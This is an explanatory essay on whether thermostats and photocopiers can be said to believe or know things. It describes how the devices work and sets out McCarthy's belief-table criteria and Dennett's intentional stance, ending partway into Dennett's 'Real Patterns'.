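# Do thermostats and photocopiers know anything? Everyday talk about machines and the idea that minds come in degrees

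## Everyday talk about machines, and how the two devices work

People often describe machines in words they normally use for one another, saying that a thermostat thinks the room is cold or that a photocopier knows it is out of paper. This is called mental-state attribution, which means saying or thinking that something has a mental state, such as knowing, noticing, wanting or feeling. It is a kind of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics, rightly or wrongly, to things that are not human. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how to interpret such sentences. Some hold that a few of them are true, in a small way, of quite simple machines. Others hold that they are a convenient way to speak about devices that have no mind at all. A related dispute is whether a thermostat, an advanced computer and a person differ only in degree.

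John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, collected examples of everyday talk about machines in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), an article he drafted for *Psychology Today*. A customer says of a vending machine, "It wants another ten cents for a lousy candy bar." Another says that an automatic teller machine thinks he is short of money because it does not yet know about the deposit he made that morning. The second customer explains the machine's mistake by a gap in its knowledge, as he would explain a human clerk's mistake, and his explanation implies that the machine will pay out once the bank has entered the deposit.

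McCarthy also takes an example from the instructions for an electric blanket, in which the manufacturer told buyers to keep the control somewhere neither hotter nor colder than the room. On a radiator, the control will "think" the whole room is hot and leave the bed too cold. On a draughty window sill, it will "think" the room is cold and overheat the bed. The quotation marks around "think" are the manufacturer's.

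Some of this talk helps people diagnose faults. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the technical paper behind the article, McCarthy describes a time when the upstairs of his house was too hot. Either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold up there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. It turned out to be neither. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Describing the possible faults in mental words separated false readings from failed actions, which the household needed to do before paying a plumber.

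People use the same vocabulary for photocopiers. In *Ricoh Aficio 2027 not seeing 8.5 x11*, a thread on a repair forum, an office worker called Fordace complained that the copier could not "see" its main tray and mentioned a bit of black plastic lying inside. A technician replied that the plastic might have come off the paper-end sensor and that "it now thinks that the tray is empty."

### How a thermostat works

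The traditional wall thermostat contains a bimetal strip, made of two thin layers of different metals, such as brass and steel, bonded together. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, and since neither layer can slide along the other, the strip bends, with the brass on the outside of the curve. It straightens again as it cools. One end is fixed to the case, and the free end carries an electrical contact. When the strip bends far enough, it opens the circuit to the furnace, and it closes the circuit when it straightens enough. Turning the dial shifts the strip relative to the fixed contact, which changes the target temperature at which the circuit opens and closes.

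If the contact opened and closed at the same temperature, the furnace would switch on and off with every draught, so designers build in a gap between the two temperatures. One way is to place a small magnet beside the contact, which holds it shut until the strip has bent hard enough to snap free, and cannot pull it shut again until the strip has come some way back. The thermostat McCarthy describes turns the heat off when the room is one degree above the target, turns it on when the room is one degree below, and leaves it as it is in between.

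Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C, the furnace warms the room by 6 degrees an hour, and the room loses 2 degrees an hour when the furnace is off. At 19 °C the contact closes and the furnace starts. The room passes 20 °C ten minutes later with the contact still closed. At 21 °C, after twenty minutes of heating, the contact opens and the furnace stops. The room then cools, passing 20 °C after half an hour with the contact still open. After an hour it is back at 19 °C, the contact closes, and the eighty-minute cycle starts again. The room is at 20 °C twice in each cycle, once with the furnace on and once with it off. Between 19 and 21 °C, then, whether the furnace is on depends on which of the two limits the room reached last, and the position of the contact is the only trace of which one it was.

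Engineers call this feedback control, which means measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target value and acting to reduce the difference. The thermostat has no separate part that does the comparing. The strip's bend varies with the temperature, and the dial sets how much bend it takes to open the contact. The strip responds to its own temperature, and to the room's only because the room's air surrounds it. A temperature control on a hot radiator can therefore be working perfectly while the room is freezing, which is the reason for the blanket maker's warning.

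### How a photocopier detects an empty tray and a jam

A photocopier has a small computer inside it, but its paper sensors are cruder than a bimetal strip. Each has two states.

A photocopier detects an empty tray with a lever. In the Ricoh service manual that covers the *Paper Lift Mechanism*, the stack of paper holds up a small arm called the feeler. When the last sheet goes, the feeler drops into a cutout in the tray's bottom plate, and the paper-end sensor changes state. *Right Tray Paper End Detection* describes a similar design, in which the sensor is a small lamp facing a light detector. While there is paper, the feeler keeps a tab between the two, blocking the light. When the paper runs out, the tab moves clear, and the processor reads that signal and turns on an indicator. The mechanism doesn't count sheets, so a piece of cardboard under the feeler would have the same effect as a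 ream of paper.

Jams are harder to detect because no part of the machine responds directly to crumpled paper, so the processor checks the sheet's progress against a timetable. *Paper Feed and Misfeed Detection Timing*, from another Ricoh service manual, gives the times for a sheet of A4 that enters sideways from the upper tray. One sensor is at the registration rollers, which line the sheet up with the image, and another is at the exit. Timing starts when the main motor starts. The front edge of the sheet must reach the registration sensor within 2.05 seconds and the exit sensor within 4.48 seconds. The processor checks that the whole sheet has passed the registration sensor at 6.50 seconds and the exit sensor at 6.78 seconds. These last two times vary with the size of the paper because they concern its back edge. If any of the four checks fails, the processor turns on a "Check Paper Path"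 light and another light that shows the location.

Other designs time the sheet from each sensor to the next. In the patent *Copy Processing System for a Reproduction Machine*, a sheet's arrival at one station starts a timed interval in which it must reach the next. If it arrives in time, the control system clears the check and starts another interval. Otherwise, it generates a fault and stops the machine. The clock pulses come from the shaft of the main drive motor, so the intervals adjust to the speed of the rollers.

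When paper jams, according to Canon's service manual for the NP 6020, the copier stores the number of copies still to be made and the operator's settings, and keeps them even when opening the front door cuts the power. Canon writes that the copier "memorizes" the number and that the microprocessor "judges" that there is a jam, without putting either verb in quotation marks. In the forum thread *Ricoh 1018 Paper jams(B)*, a technician explains that the jam warning on that model turns off only after the door switch has registered the door opening and closing, so a bad switch keeps the warning on even when the paper path is clear.

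So the processor depends entirely on its sensors, and sensors can stick. A technician writing in *mp 301spf jamming* reports two service calls for a registration lever that sometimes failed to swing back after a sheet had passed. If this happened in the machine with the four checks, a sheet would arrive on time, push the lever over and move on towards the exit, but the lever would stay where it was. At 6.50 seconds the processor would read the registration sensor, get the same signal that a sheet lying there would produce, and turn on the jam lights. The user would open the machine and find nothing. If she switched it off and on again, the processor would check both sensors at start-up, get the same signal, and turn the lights back on. On the real machine the fault was harder to find, because the lever swung back whenever someone opened the side cover to look, but a good cleaning fixed it.

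Electrical faults do the same thing. Ricoh's table of *Electrical Component Defects* lists the symptom of each broken sensor. A short circuit at the registration sensor brings up the Paper Jam message when no paper is there. A break in the paper-end circuit lights the Paper End indicator when the tray has paper in it, and a short in that circuit keeps the indicator dark when the tray is empty. The machine then shows a jam message whenever someone tries to copy from that tray, presumably because no sheet reaches the first checkpoint.

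To find the cause of a false message, a technician has to check the sensor's signal directly. In Minolta's procedure for the Di450, the technician removes the misfed sheet and calls up the suspect sensor's value on a service screen, where "0" means blocked. The technician then moves the lever by hand to see whether the value changes. That digit is the only information the sensor provides about paper at that point in the path.

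### The mental words

McCarthy declined to define the mental terms. "We understand human mental processes only slightly better than a fish understands swimming," he wrote in the 1983 article. Rough definitions are still enough to distinguish different claims.

To believe something is to take it to be so, whether or not it is true. Knowledge is stricter because one can know only what is true. Most philosophers add that the knower must be right by more than luck. So the copier with the broken sensor cannot know that its tray is empty when the tray holds two hundred sheets, whatever one thinks about machine minds. The technician on the forum used "thinks" for a case like this. Noticing also requires truth, because to notice something is to come to know it, at a particular moment, by perceiving it.

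Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. In this technical sense, the word does not mean acting on purpose. Experience is conscious feeling, such as what it is like to be cold or in pain. Belief seems possible without experience, since a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France but feels nothing. So "the thermostat thinks the room is cold" and "the thermostat feels the cold" are separate claims, and a reasonable person could take the first seriously and dismiss the second.

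### Four ways to take the sentence

Somebody at the copier says, "It knows it's out of paper." On the literal reading, this is true, and the copier knows the tray is empty in the same sense that a colleague who had looked inside would know it.

Few people would say without qualification that a copier knows it is out of paper. The usual qualification gives a literal but thin reading, on which the copier really does know this but hardly anything else follows. It need not understand what paper is, or know that it is a copier. McCarthy compares this to saying that a dog wants to go out. The speaker means it, but isn't claiming that the dog can form the thought "I want to go out". McCarthy treats the thermostat the same way, allowing it only three possible beliefs (too hot, too cold, OK). It is hard to say how little "knows" can imply before its meaning changes. If it means only that the paper-end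 sensor has changed state, the speaker has given the word a new sense and is no longer likening the copier to a person.

On the as-if reading, saying that a machine knows something is a convenient way of saying that it behaves as though it knew, without claiming that it has anything like knowledge. Minsky (1982), another founder of the field, described a similar view in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, though he did not share it. He wrote that the common opinion of computers in general was that they give a superficial imitation of thinking without really thinking.

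Finally, the remark may be playful. McCarthy's example of silly anthropomorphism is someone who shouts "This terminal hates me!" and hits it. In an earlier draft he also included Murphy's laws, such as the one that bread always falls buttered side down, and he was unsure whether anyone who gives a car or a boat a personality takes it seriously. A fair way to tell play from as-if talk is to ask what the hearer should do next. Someone who hears "It knows it's out of paper" can go and get more, but "It hates me" gives the hearer nothing to act on.

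A speaker can move between these readings without noticing, as McCarthy does within a few pages. He says there is no need to ascribe to the teller machine the thought that the account is empty. It is enough to say that its designers made it act as if it had that thought, and that a customer should treat it accordingly. This is an as-if reading. But he reads the blanket control literally, if thinly, when he says that "thinks" is fine and that the manufacturer could have dropped the quotation marks. The words alone, then, may not show which reading a speaker has in mind. A speaker who does mean the sentence literally may also be wrong about the machine.

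### Meaning and degree

McCarthy also asks whether having mental qualities is "an all-or-nothing question". Answering this does not settle what everyday talk about machines means, or vice versa.

The as-if reading could still be right about thermostats even if machines and humans lie on one psychological scale with no point at which mind begins, as the continuum claim holds. Height is also a continuum, and no exact number of centimetres makes a man tall, but a man of 150 centimetres is not even slightly tall. "Believes" may likewise apply only to systems with a good deal of whatever the scale measures.

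Suppose instead that the literal reading is right about the copier. A sharp step could still separate it from the thermostat. On a threshold view, a system must meet some definite condition before it has any beliefs at all. Suppose, for illustration, that the system must combine signals from more than one sensor. The copier meets this condition, since its processor uses two sensors to follow a sheet, but the thermostat, with its one strip, does not. It would then be literally true that the copier knows things and false that the thermostat believes anything, with nothing in between. Someone who gives all such talk an as-if reading is also free to accept or reject a sharp step. Thermostats, copiers and computers might form a smooth series of mindless devices, with people either at the far end of the series or outside it altogether.

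The two questions also call for different evidence. Listening to office workers may show what they mean by "knows", which a wiring diagram will not show. But listening to them cannot show whether a copier has a little of what they have.

McCarthy asks whether some machines might do "some of these things and not others", or do them "to some extent". These are two different ways of having less of a mind. A machine might have three beliefs but no wishes, memories or feelings, or it might only half believe anything. The scale also can't simply be one of complexity. In a note to the 1979 paper, McCarthy points out that a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to find any beliefs or goals to ascribe to a car.

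## McCarthy's case that a thermostat has beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy starts with two tests for any statement that credits a machine with a belief, a want or another mental quality. The statement is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair or improve it. McCarthy thinks it is legitimate to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but not very useful, since anyone can understand a simple thermostat without saying so. He defends the sentence partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy thinking, and partly because the thermostat is simple enough to make clear what ascribing a belief involves.

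McCarthy also ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and declines to answer anyone who says that a machine must do something more before it can have any of them. In an early draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he explains that a definition of mind that required most human qualities would exclude every existing machine. People would then lose the help that ordinary psychology gives them in understanding machines.

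### Beliefs in a program whose listing we have

McCarthy tests his view on a hard case, a computer program whose complete listing is available. In principle, someone could predict what the program will do by simulating it and its surroundings, without mentioning belief. He gives six reasons for mentioning it anyway. People usually can't observe the state of a running program directly, and what they do learn may be easiest to state as a belief or a goal. The simulation might be a billion times too slow, or need facts about the surroundings that nobody has. A statement about beliefs can cover more cases than any number of simulations, and it may be easier to understand than the listing. It is probably close to what the designer had in mind, so a repairer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief. The repairer then needs to look at the details only far enough to see how the machine stores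 that belief and what caused it. The difference between two programs may also be easiest to describe as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy's example is a time-sharing system, the program that divided a large computer's time among many users. A user complains that the system won't run his job. Perhaps it believes that he doesn't want to run, that he has just run, or that he has used up his quota. Someone who knows little about how the system works internally can often test each possibility.

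McCarthy acknowledges that all six reasons concern limits on what people can find out or work out. To see whether someone who knew all the physics would still need beliefs, he turns to John Conway's Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three are. Conway and Bill Gosper showed that patterns of cells could form self-reproducing computers. McCarthy imagines robots made of such patterns, each of which knows the rule and the starting position of its world. A robot can calculate its world's history, but only more slowly than the world runs, so it never catches up with the present. No faster method could work for every pattern, because a robot that could predict its own next action could then do something else.

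McCarthy therefore claims that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots and expect them to act accordingly. He admits he has no idea how to prove this. The robots need some shortcut, but the example doesn't show that the shortcut has to be ascribing beliefs. It also doesn't support ascribing beliefs to a thermostat, because anyone can predict what a thermostat will do next from the temperature, the dial and the position of the contact.

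### A test for assigning beliefs

McCarthy specifies a machine's beliefs by writing B(s,p), which means that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. For a machine of known structure, B amounts to a table that lists the sentences the machine believes in each state. The observer chooses the language of these sentences, and the machine need not contain them in any form. McCarthy can therefore discuss the beliefs of dogs and corporations as well as thermostats.

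A table can be absurd, such as one on which a thermostat believes that Napoleon won at Waterloo whenever its contact is closed. McCarthy thinks no single formula could pick out the beliefs of every machine in every world. Instead he proposes a test of whole tables, β(W,M,B), which means that B is a good account of belief for machine M in world W. He calls this a second-order definition because β applies to B, which is itself a predicate that applies to the machine. A good table gives the machine the beliefs we would expect it to have, which may be false.

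McCarthy lists these criteria for a good table:

- The machine's beliefs include fairly obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs.
- They change in a reasonable way, and not too fast. New beliefs follow from old ones or arrive as messages or observations.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- If some of them express goals, the machine does what it believes will achieve those goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless the table also gives it a goal that involves lying.
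- Where needed, they include beliefs about the machine's own beliefs.
- They are as few as possible, and change as little as possible, while still accounting for what the machine does.

McCarthy makes the last of these, economy, more exact. Suppose table B2 contains every belief in table B1 and some extra ones, so that B1(s,p) implies B2(s,p) for every s and p, but not the other way round. If B1 accounts for all the changes of state and outputs that B2 does, McCarthy chooses B1.

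McCarthy uses economy to avoid giving beliefs to stones. Suppose B2 gives a stone the belief that it is in the right place and the goal of staying there. The stone stays where it is, as a rational stone with that belief and goal would, but so would a stone with no beliefs or goals. An empty table, B1, therefore accounts for everything the stone does, and economy rules out adding anything to it.

### Three beliefs or two?

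McCarthy's table lists only three beliefs for the thermostat, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. He adds the goal that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on, and none about its own beliefs. It doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language.

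The table meets the criteria fairly well. The beliefs come from observation, lead to actions that serve the goal, and are consistent. McCarthy attributes their consistency to their independence, but they actually exclude one another, and a better explanation is that the thermostat never has two at once. Other criteria don't apply, because the thermostat draws no consequences from its beliefs and sends the furnace commands rather than assertions. McCarthy concedes that the table is only modestly useful for one thermostat. It is more useful for thermostats in general, because they measure temperature in different ways but can all have the same three beliefs.

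McCarthy also considers a slightly richer set of beliefs, with one about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. This version would suit someone investigating errors in the thermometer. If a room is too warm because the thermostat believes "The room is too cold", that belief alone doesn't show whether the reading or the target is wrong.

McCarthy says that he assigns the three beliefs to the thermostat's states "in the obvious way", but this is not so obvious for a wall thermostat, because its contact has only two positions. The contact alone gives us two beliefs, "too cold" while it is closed and "too hot" while it is open. To find a third, we have to look at the bend of the strip, which can be below the closing point, past the opening point or in between.

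The choice between strip and contact changes what the thermostat believes. Suppose it is set to 20 °C and switches at 19 and 21, with the furnace on for twenty minutes and off for sixty. If its beliefs depend on the strip, it believes that the room is OK for almost the whole eighty minutes. If they depend on the contact, it believes that the room is too cold for twenty minutes and too hot for sixty, and never that it is OK. The strip table makes belief depend on the present temperature, as an observation should, but it cannot by itself explain why the furnace is on at 20 °C when the room is warming and off at the same temperature when it is cooling. The contact table explains what the furnace does at every moment, but it gives the thermostat a false belief whenever the room is exactly right.

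Economy also counts against the third belief, "The room is OK". If we delete it from the strip table, the thermostat believes nothing between 19 and 21 °C, and it leaves the furnace alone because it has no belief that calls for a change. The shorter table accounts for the same behaviour, so by McCarthy's own rule we should choose it and ascribe only two beliefs to the thermostat. A defender might reply that a thermostat with a goal ought to be able to believe that it has reached it, but nothing the thermostat does depends on that belief.

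This small disagreement illustrates a general objection that the criteria are too vague to exclude rival tables. Stuart (1993), in *When is it Justifiable to Ascribe Mental States to Non-Human Systems?*, describes a similar worry from the AI researcher Rosenschein. If a machine's knowledge depends on how its designer interprets its symbols, the designer can change what it knows by reinterpreting them, even though nothing changes in the machine or the world.

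McCarthy expects the objection. He wants the criteria to stay rather vague, because belief covers a family of cases, and he doubts that equally good but radically different tables exist for any system of practical interest. If they did, he says, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we say about our acquaintances. He compares finding a table to solving a cryptogram. Solvers rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but they almost never find two unless the cryptogram is very short.

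The cryptogram comparison supports McCarthy's case for ascribing beliefs to people, and perhaps to time-sharing systems, but not to thermostats. People say and do thousands of things that an account of their beliefs would have to fit. A thermostat only switches a furnace on and off, so it is like a very short cryptogram, which can have more than one solution.

McCarthy can fall back on saying that a machine believes p only when every reasonably good table assigns it that belief. The strip table and the contact table agree below 19 °C, where both assign "too cold", and above 21 °C, where both assign "too hot". In a house that has cooled to 15 °C overnight, the thermostat would believe that the room is too cold, but for most of an ordinary day it would believe nothing. So the disagreement between these two tables reduces the thermostat's possible beliefs but again leaves two.

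### The copier with the stuck lever

McCarthy's examples do not include a photocopier, but his criteria apply to one, such as the copier whose registration lever stays pushed over after a sheet has passed. The copier's state has to include its clock as well as its sensors, because the same signal means a sheet is passing normally at three seconds but a jam at 6.50 seconds. A simple table assigns the copier the belief "Paper is stuck at the registration rollers" if the lever is over at start-up or still over at 6.50 seconds. The table also assigns it the goal of keeping the paper path clear.

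The copier's belief that paper is stuck inside comes from observation, and turning on the jam lights serves its goal, since the user can remove the paper and the copier can't. The copier has one advantage over the thermostat, because its "Check Paper Path" light is close to an assertion, and nobody would suppose that the copier had a motive for lying. It is worse at drawing obvious conclusions from its beliefs. A person who put one sheet into the machine and saw it come out would conclude that none was left inside, but the copier's processor doesn't. We can avoid this difficulty by not ascribing to the copier the belief that the sheet came out, which nothing it does requires anyway.

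The copier's belief is false, which β allows. This false belief explains why the jam lights come back even though the user finds no paper. A technician who suspects a false belief can follow McCarthy's recommendation and look for where the machine stores it and what caused it. On Minolta's Di450, the digit on the service screen would show the belief.

But a rival table is possible here too, in which the copier believes only that the lever is over. That belief is true, so the copier has made no mistake. This table has the same number of beliefs, in the same states, and accounts for the same lights, so we can't choose between the two on grounds of economy. McCarthy also prefers a table that fits a family of machines to one that fits a single machine. A copier that detected paper by reflected light would have no lever to have beliefs about, but "Paper is stuck" would still fit. By the same rule,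 "The room is too cold" is better than "The strip is nearly straight", since an electronic thermostat has no strip. This gives us a reason to describe the copier in terms of paper. It is harder to settle whether the copier's state really is about paper, because that reason comes from our wish to use one description for many machines rather than from the copier itself.

### Stuck valves, cut wires and cars

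McCarthy's diagnosis of his own heating system shows how he would ascribe beliefs to machines in practice. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and another kept the central water supply at the right temperature by switching the furnace on and off. Once the household knew that the problem was a stuck valve and not a false belief, they shut the whole system down until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy remarks that the system could physically have done this itself but lacked "the knowledge or the will".

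The controller couldn't stop the water, but McCarthy sees no reason to say that it knew this. It therefore couldn't report the failure or allow for it. A more advanced system, he says, would know whether its actions had succeeded. By that standard, the photocopier was already more advanced than his heating system, because it checked at set times whether the rollers had moved the paper.

Saying that the controller tried and couldn't means, roughly, that the water would have stopped if the valve had been free. McCarthy holds that such statements have a definite meaning only within a simplified theory that divides the world into separate quantities, so that we can imagine changing one and leaving the others alone. In his example, two ski instructors discuss a pupil's fall. One says that the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and the other says that he failed to put his weight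 on the downhill ski. After watching a film, they agree that the first was right. They can agree because they share a rough theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine a complete alternative world.

Statements about belief work the same way. "If the thermostat had believed that the room was too cold, the furnace would have come on" is definite within a theory that treats the belief and the wiring as separate items. Physics has no separate item for the belief, and one could change the belief by cooling the strip, turning the dial or bending the metal. McCarthy thinks people can often agree on whether such statements are true within a theory even if they disagree about whether to accept the theory as a whole.

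He then supposes that someone has cut the wires between a thermostat and the furnace. The strip still bends and the contact still closes when the room cools, but the furnace doesn't respond. McCarthy would like to say that the thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold, and his reason is that saying so might help someone fix it. His "excuse" is that our language can distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. This description is useful to a repairer, who learns that the fault lies somewhere after the thermostat. But it weakens the criterion about goals, because this thermostat can do nothing to achieve its goal.

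McCarthy doesn't explain why it is hard to credit cars with beliefs or goals, but his criteria suggest an answer. A car speeds up when the driver presses the pedal and turns when he turns the wheel, even if there is a wall ahead. Crediting the car with a goal of its own would not explain this behavior. McCarthy thinks the same may be true of a computer's basic hardware without its program. But cruise control measures the car's speed and acts to keep it near a target, so it should qualify for beliefs on the same grounds as the thermostat. Whether a device qualifies depends on how it uses what it measures, so merely adding parts to a car does not help.

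### Good and bad anthropomorphism

The criteria also help explain why McCarthy rejects "This terminal hates me!" In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he says that ascribing human characteristics to a thing is a good idea when it lets us say something we could not say as conveniently in another way. He says that liking someone involves wanting that person's welfare, which requires a concept of welfare. Hating someone presumably requires one too. We don't need to ascribe such a concept to a terminal to explain why it loses a line of text, so the criterion of economy rules it out.

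Anthropomorphism can be bad even when people mean it seriously. In the early draft, McCarthy's examples include religions that explained lightning as the hammer of Thor or Zeus. Believers acted on this explanation by trying to work out what the gods wanted so that they could placate them. The method failed, and the explanation gave bad predictions, because the gods were not causing the lightning.

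McCarthy also warns that people easily fool themselves when they want to believe something, and that they must not give a machine properties it lacks. Jessica (2026) quotes this warning in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a blog post that takes its full title from his article. Jessica complains that computer scientists give technical things a social significance without thinking through what this implies.

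### Useful, but true?

A description can give good predictions and still be false. Sailors, for example, can navigate by supposing that the stars revolve around the Earth. Stuart objects that McCarthy goes too far, because he begins by ascribing beliefs to machines where that helps people and ends by writing as though machines really had mental lives, however limited. She cites his remark that present machines have "rather varied little minds".

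McCarthy's main defence compares machines with people. He says that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for people, and that we do it in both cases to understand what they will do and how our actions will affect them. He compares belief with the electron, which physicists accept as part of a theory that predicts experimental results, without defining it in isolation.

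The comparison between beliefs and electrons works better for people than for thermostats. Physicists believe in electrons partly because no theory without them does as well. The bimetal strip and the contact explain the thermostat better than beliefs do, and McCarthy agrees that this explanation is enough. He could answer that one level of description need not compete with another. Programmers ignore transistors, for example, and their programs are still real. This is a good reply to the claim that the bimetal strip disproves the belief, but it doesn't show that the higher-level description has to mention belief, because "the thermostat reads 17 and is set to 20" contains the same information.

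McCarthy narrowed his claim a little in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), a draft reply to the philosopher John Searle, who had dismissed the idea that thermostats have beliefs. McCarthy denies that telephones, light switches and calculators believe anything. He says it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when someone's knowledge about it is best expressed that way, which is "sometimes" true of thermostats. For example, a child can understand that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot.

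A light switch meets the earlier criteria nearly as well as a thermostat, since we could say it believes somebody wants light and has the goal of providing it. McCarthy relies on the condition about someone's knowledge to exclude the switch, because nobody needs that description. But a heating engineer doesn't need to describe the thermostat as having beliefs either. If having beliefs depended on such needs, the same thermostat would have them for the child and lack them for the engineer. It is more natural to say that the description is useful to the child but not to the engineer, and that whether it is true is a separate matter.

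McCarthy's remaining argument is an analogy with numbers. Nobody would have invented a number system to deal only with zero and one, but the system is simpler if it includes them. In the same way, he says, a theory of belief should include the thermostat as its number one and a stone as its zero. This is a good reason for someone building such a theory to count the thermostat's states as beliefs, even though several of the criteria have nothing to apply to in a thermostat. But mathematicians could decide to call zero a number, and supporters and critics of the idea that thermostats have beliefs disagree about whether we can decide what counts as a belief in the same way. To show that the thermostat really has beliefs, and not only that it is useful to say so, McCarthy also needs the claim that a system has beliefs whenever a good enough table fits it. He assumes this in his criteria but gives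 no separate argument for it.

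## Dennett's case that belief is a matter of successful prediction

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that a system has beliefs whenever ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough, because there is nothing more to having beliefs. McCarthy assumed this claim and gave criteria for choosing which beliefs to ascribe to a machine. Dennett defends it as an account of what makes anything a believer, and he applies the same account to people and machines.

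### One machine, predicted three ways

Ten years earlier, in *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) had described three ways someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He called them stances.

From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of physics and the state of every circuit to work out what the machine will print. This would succeed in principle, but nobody could keep track of so many variables. From the design stance, she would ignore what the machine is made of, assume that every part works, and follow its program. This is less work, but Dennett thought the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, she treats the machine as a rational agent. She works out the best move given what it wants (to win, and to keep its queen) and what it knows (where the pieces are),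 and expects the machine to make that move.

Each shortcut adds a risk. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly. The same person can switch between stances, taking the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

All three methods also work on a thermostat set to 20 °C in a cooling room. An observer can calculate how far the brass and steel will straighten at 19 °C, read the dial and assume that the thermostat works, or say that it wants the room at 20 °C and will soon believe that the room is too cold. With each method, she will predict that the furnace is about to start. Talking about belief takes her no less effort than reading the dial. If paint had covered the contact, she could predict that the furnace would stay off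 only by using the first method.

### What it takes to be a believer

In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really believed anything. He wrote that the predictions would be the same whether one called what one ascribed to it beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", which is close to the as-if reading. By 1981 he had dropped this caution and said that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, to be a believer is to be "reliably and voluminously" predictable from that stance, and to believe a particular thing is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

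Dennett's definition requires a believer's behavior to be both reliably and voluminously predictable from its beliefs and desires. The thermostat easily meets the first requirement but barely meets the second. Someone who knows what a colleague believes and wants can predict thousands of different things about her, but the thermostat's beliefs yield only two predictions, that the furnace will go on and that it will go off. Dennett calls the thermostat about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment.

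The stance's basic rule is also to ascribe the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose. This means ascribing belief in every truth that matters to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves many true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next bar stool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it.

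Dennett finds that the strategy works almost everywhere, on people, mammals, fish and even clams. We can predict that a clam will stay shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. He extends the strategy to plants, advising gardeners in places with late spring storms to choose apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He also quotes an electrician who told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett admits that this list mixes serious ascriptions with metaphors and outright frauds. He declines to sort the real believers from the rest, because he thinks the sorting would go on forever unless someone ended it by decree.

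### The lectern and the Martians

This definition is so broad that it may exclude nothing. Dennett tests it on the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, then by staying put it does what a rational agent would do, like McCarthy's stone. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict before. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit.

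Dennett excludes the lectern because treating it as a believer adds nothing to what we know. By that test, whether a thermostat is a believer depends on who is observing it. It is one for McCarthy's child but not for a heating engineer, who already knows how it works. A physicist who could calculate the path of every particle would have to conclude that people aren't believers either.

Dennett agrees that it would be intolerable if belief depended on the observer, and admits that he had sometimes written as though it did. He replies that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. The child and the engineer would both predict the furnace's behavior correctly by using it. This makes belief independent of the observer, but it also seems to make the lectern a believer again, since anyone who predicted that a contented lectern would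 stay put would be right too.

Dennett retells a story that the philosopher Robert Nozick had used to press the worry about observers. Martians arrive who are so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as a cloud of particles and can predict, days ahead, the ink marks on the tape that reports the closing prices, without needing to suppose that any broker wants or believes anything. Nozick asks whether, from their point of view, we would not be believers at all.

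Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He could have dialled with another finger, or sent the order in some other way, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Unless the Martians see that countless different movements would have counted as placing that order, they do not understand why the market moved. Dennett says that this pattern can be described only from the intentional stance.

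Dennett adds a contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone and hear her ask whether her husband is bringing the boss to dinner, tell him to pick up some wine, and urge him to drive carefully. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate every turn and near collision on the way. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to him. Dennett notices a flaw in his story, since the Martian can't bet with the human without treating him as someone who believes things and wants to win. He takes this as further support for his case. He argues that beings who observe, predict and communicate have to regard themselves as believers, so the Martians must at least have the concept of a believer.

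### Patterns that save space

The argument in *True Believers* depends on the idea that a pattern can exist whether or not anybody notices it. Dennett (1991) makes this idea precise in *Real Patterns*. He prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced them all by printing ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which gives five black bars. It also added random noise, more to some frames than to others. In one frame, the noise completely hides the bars.

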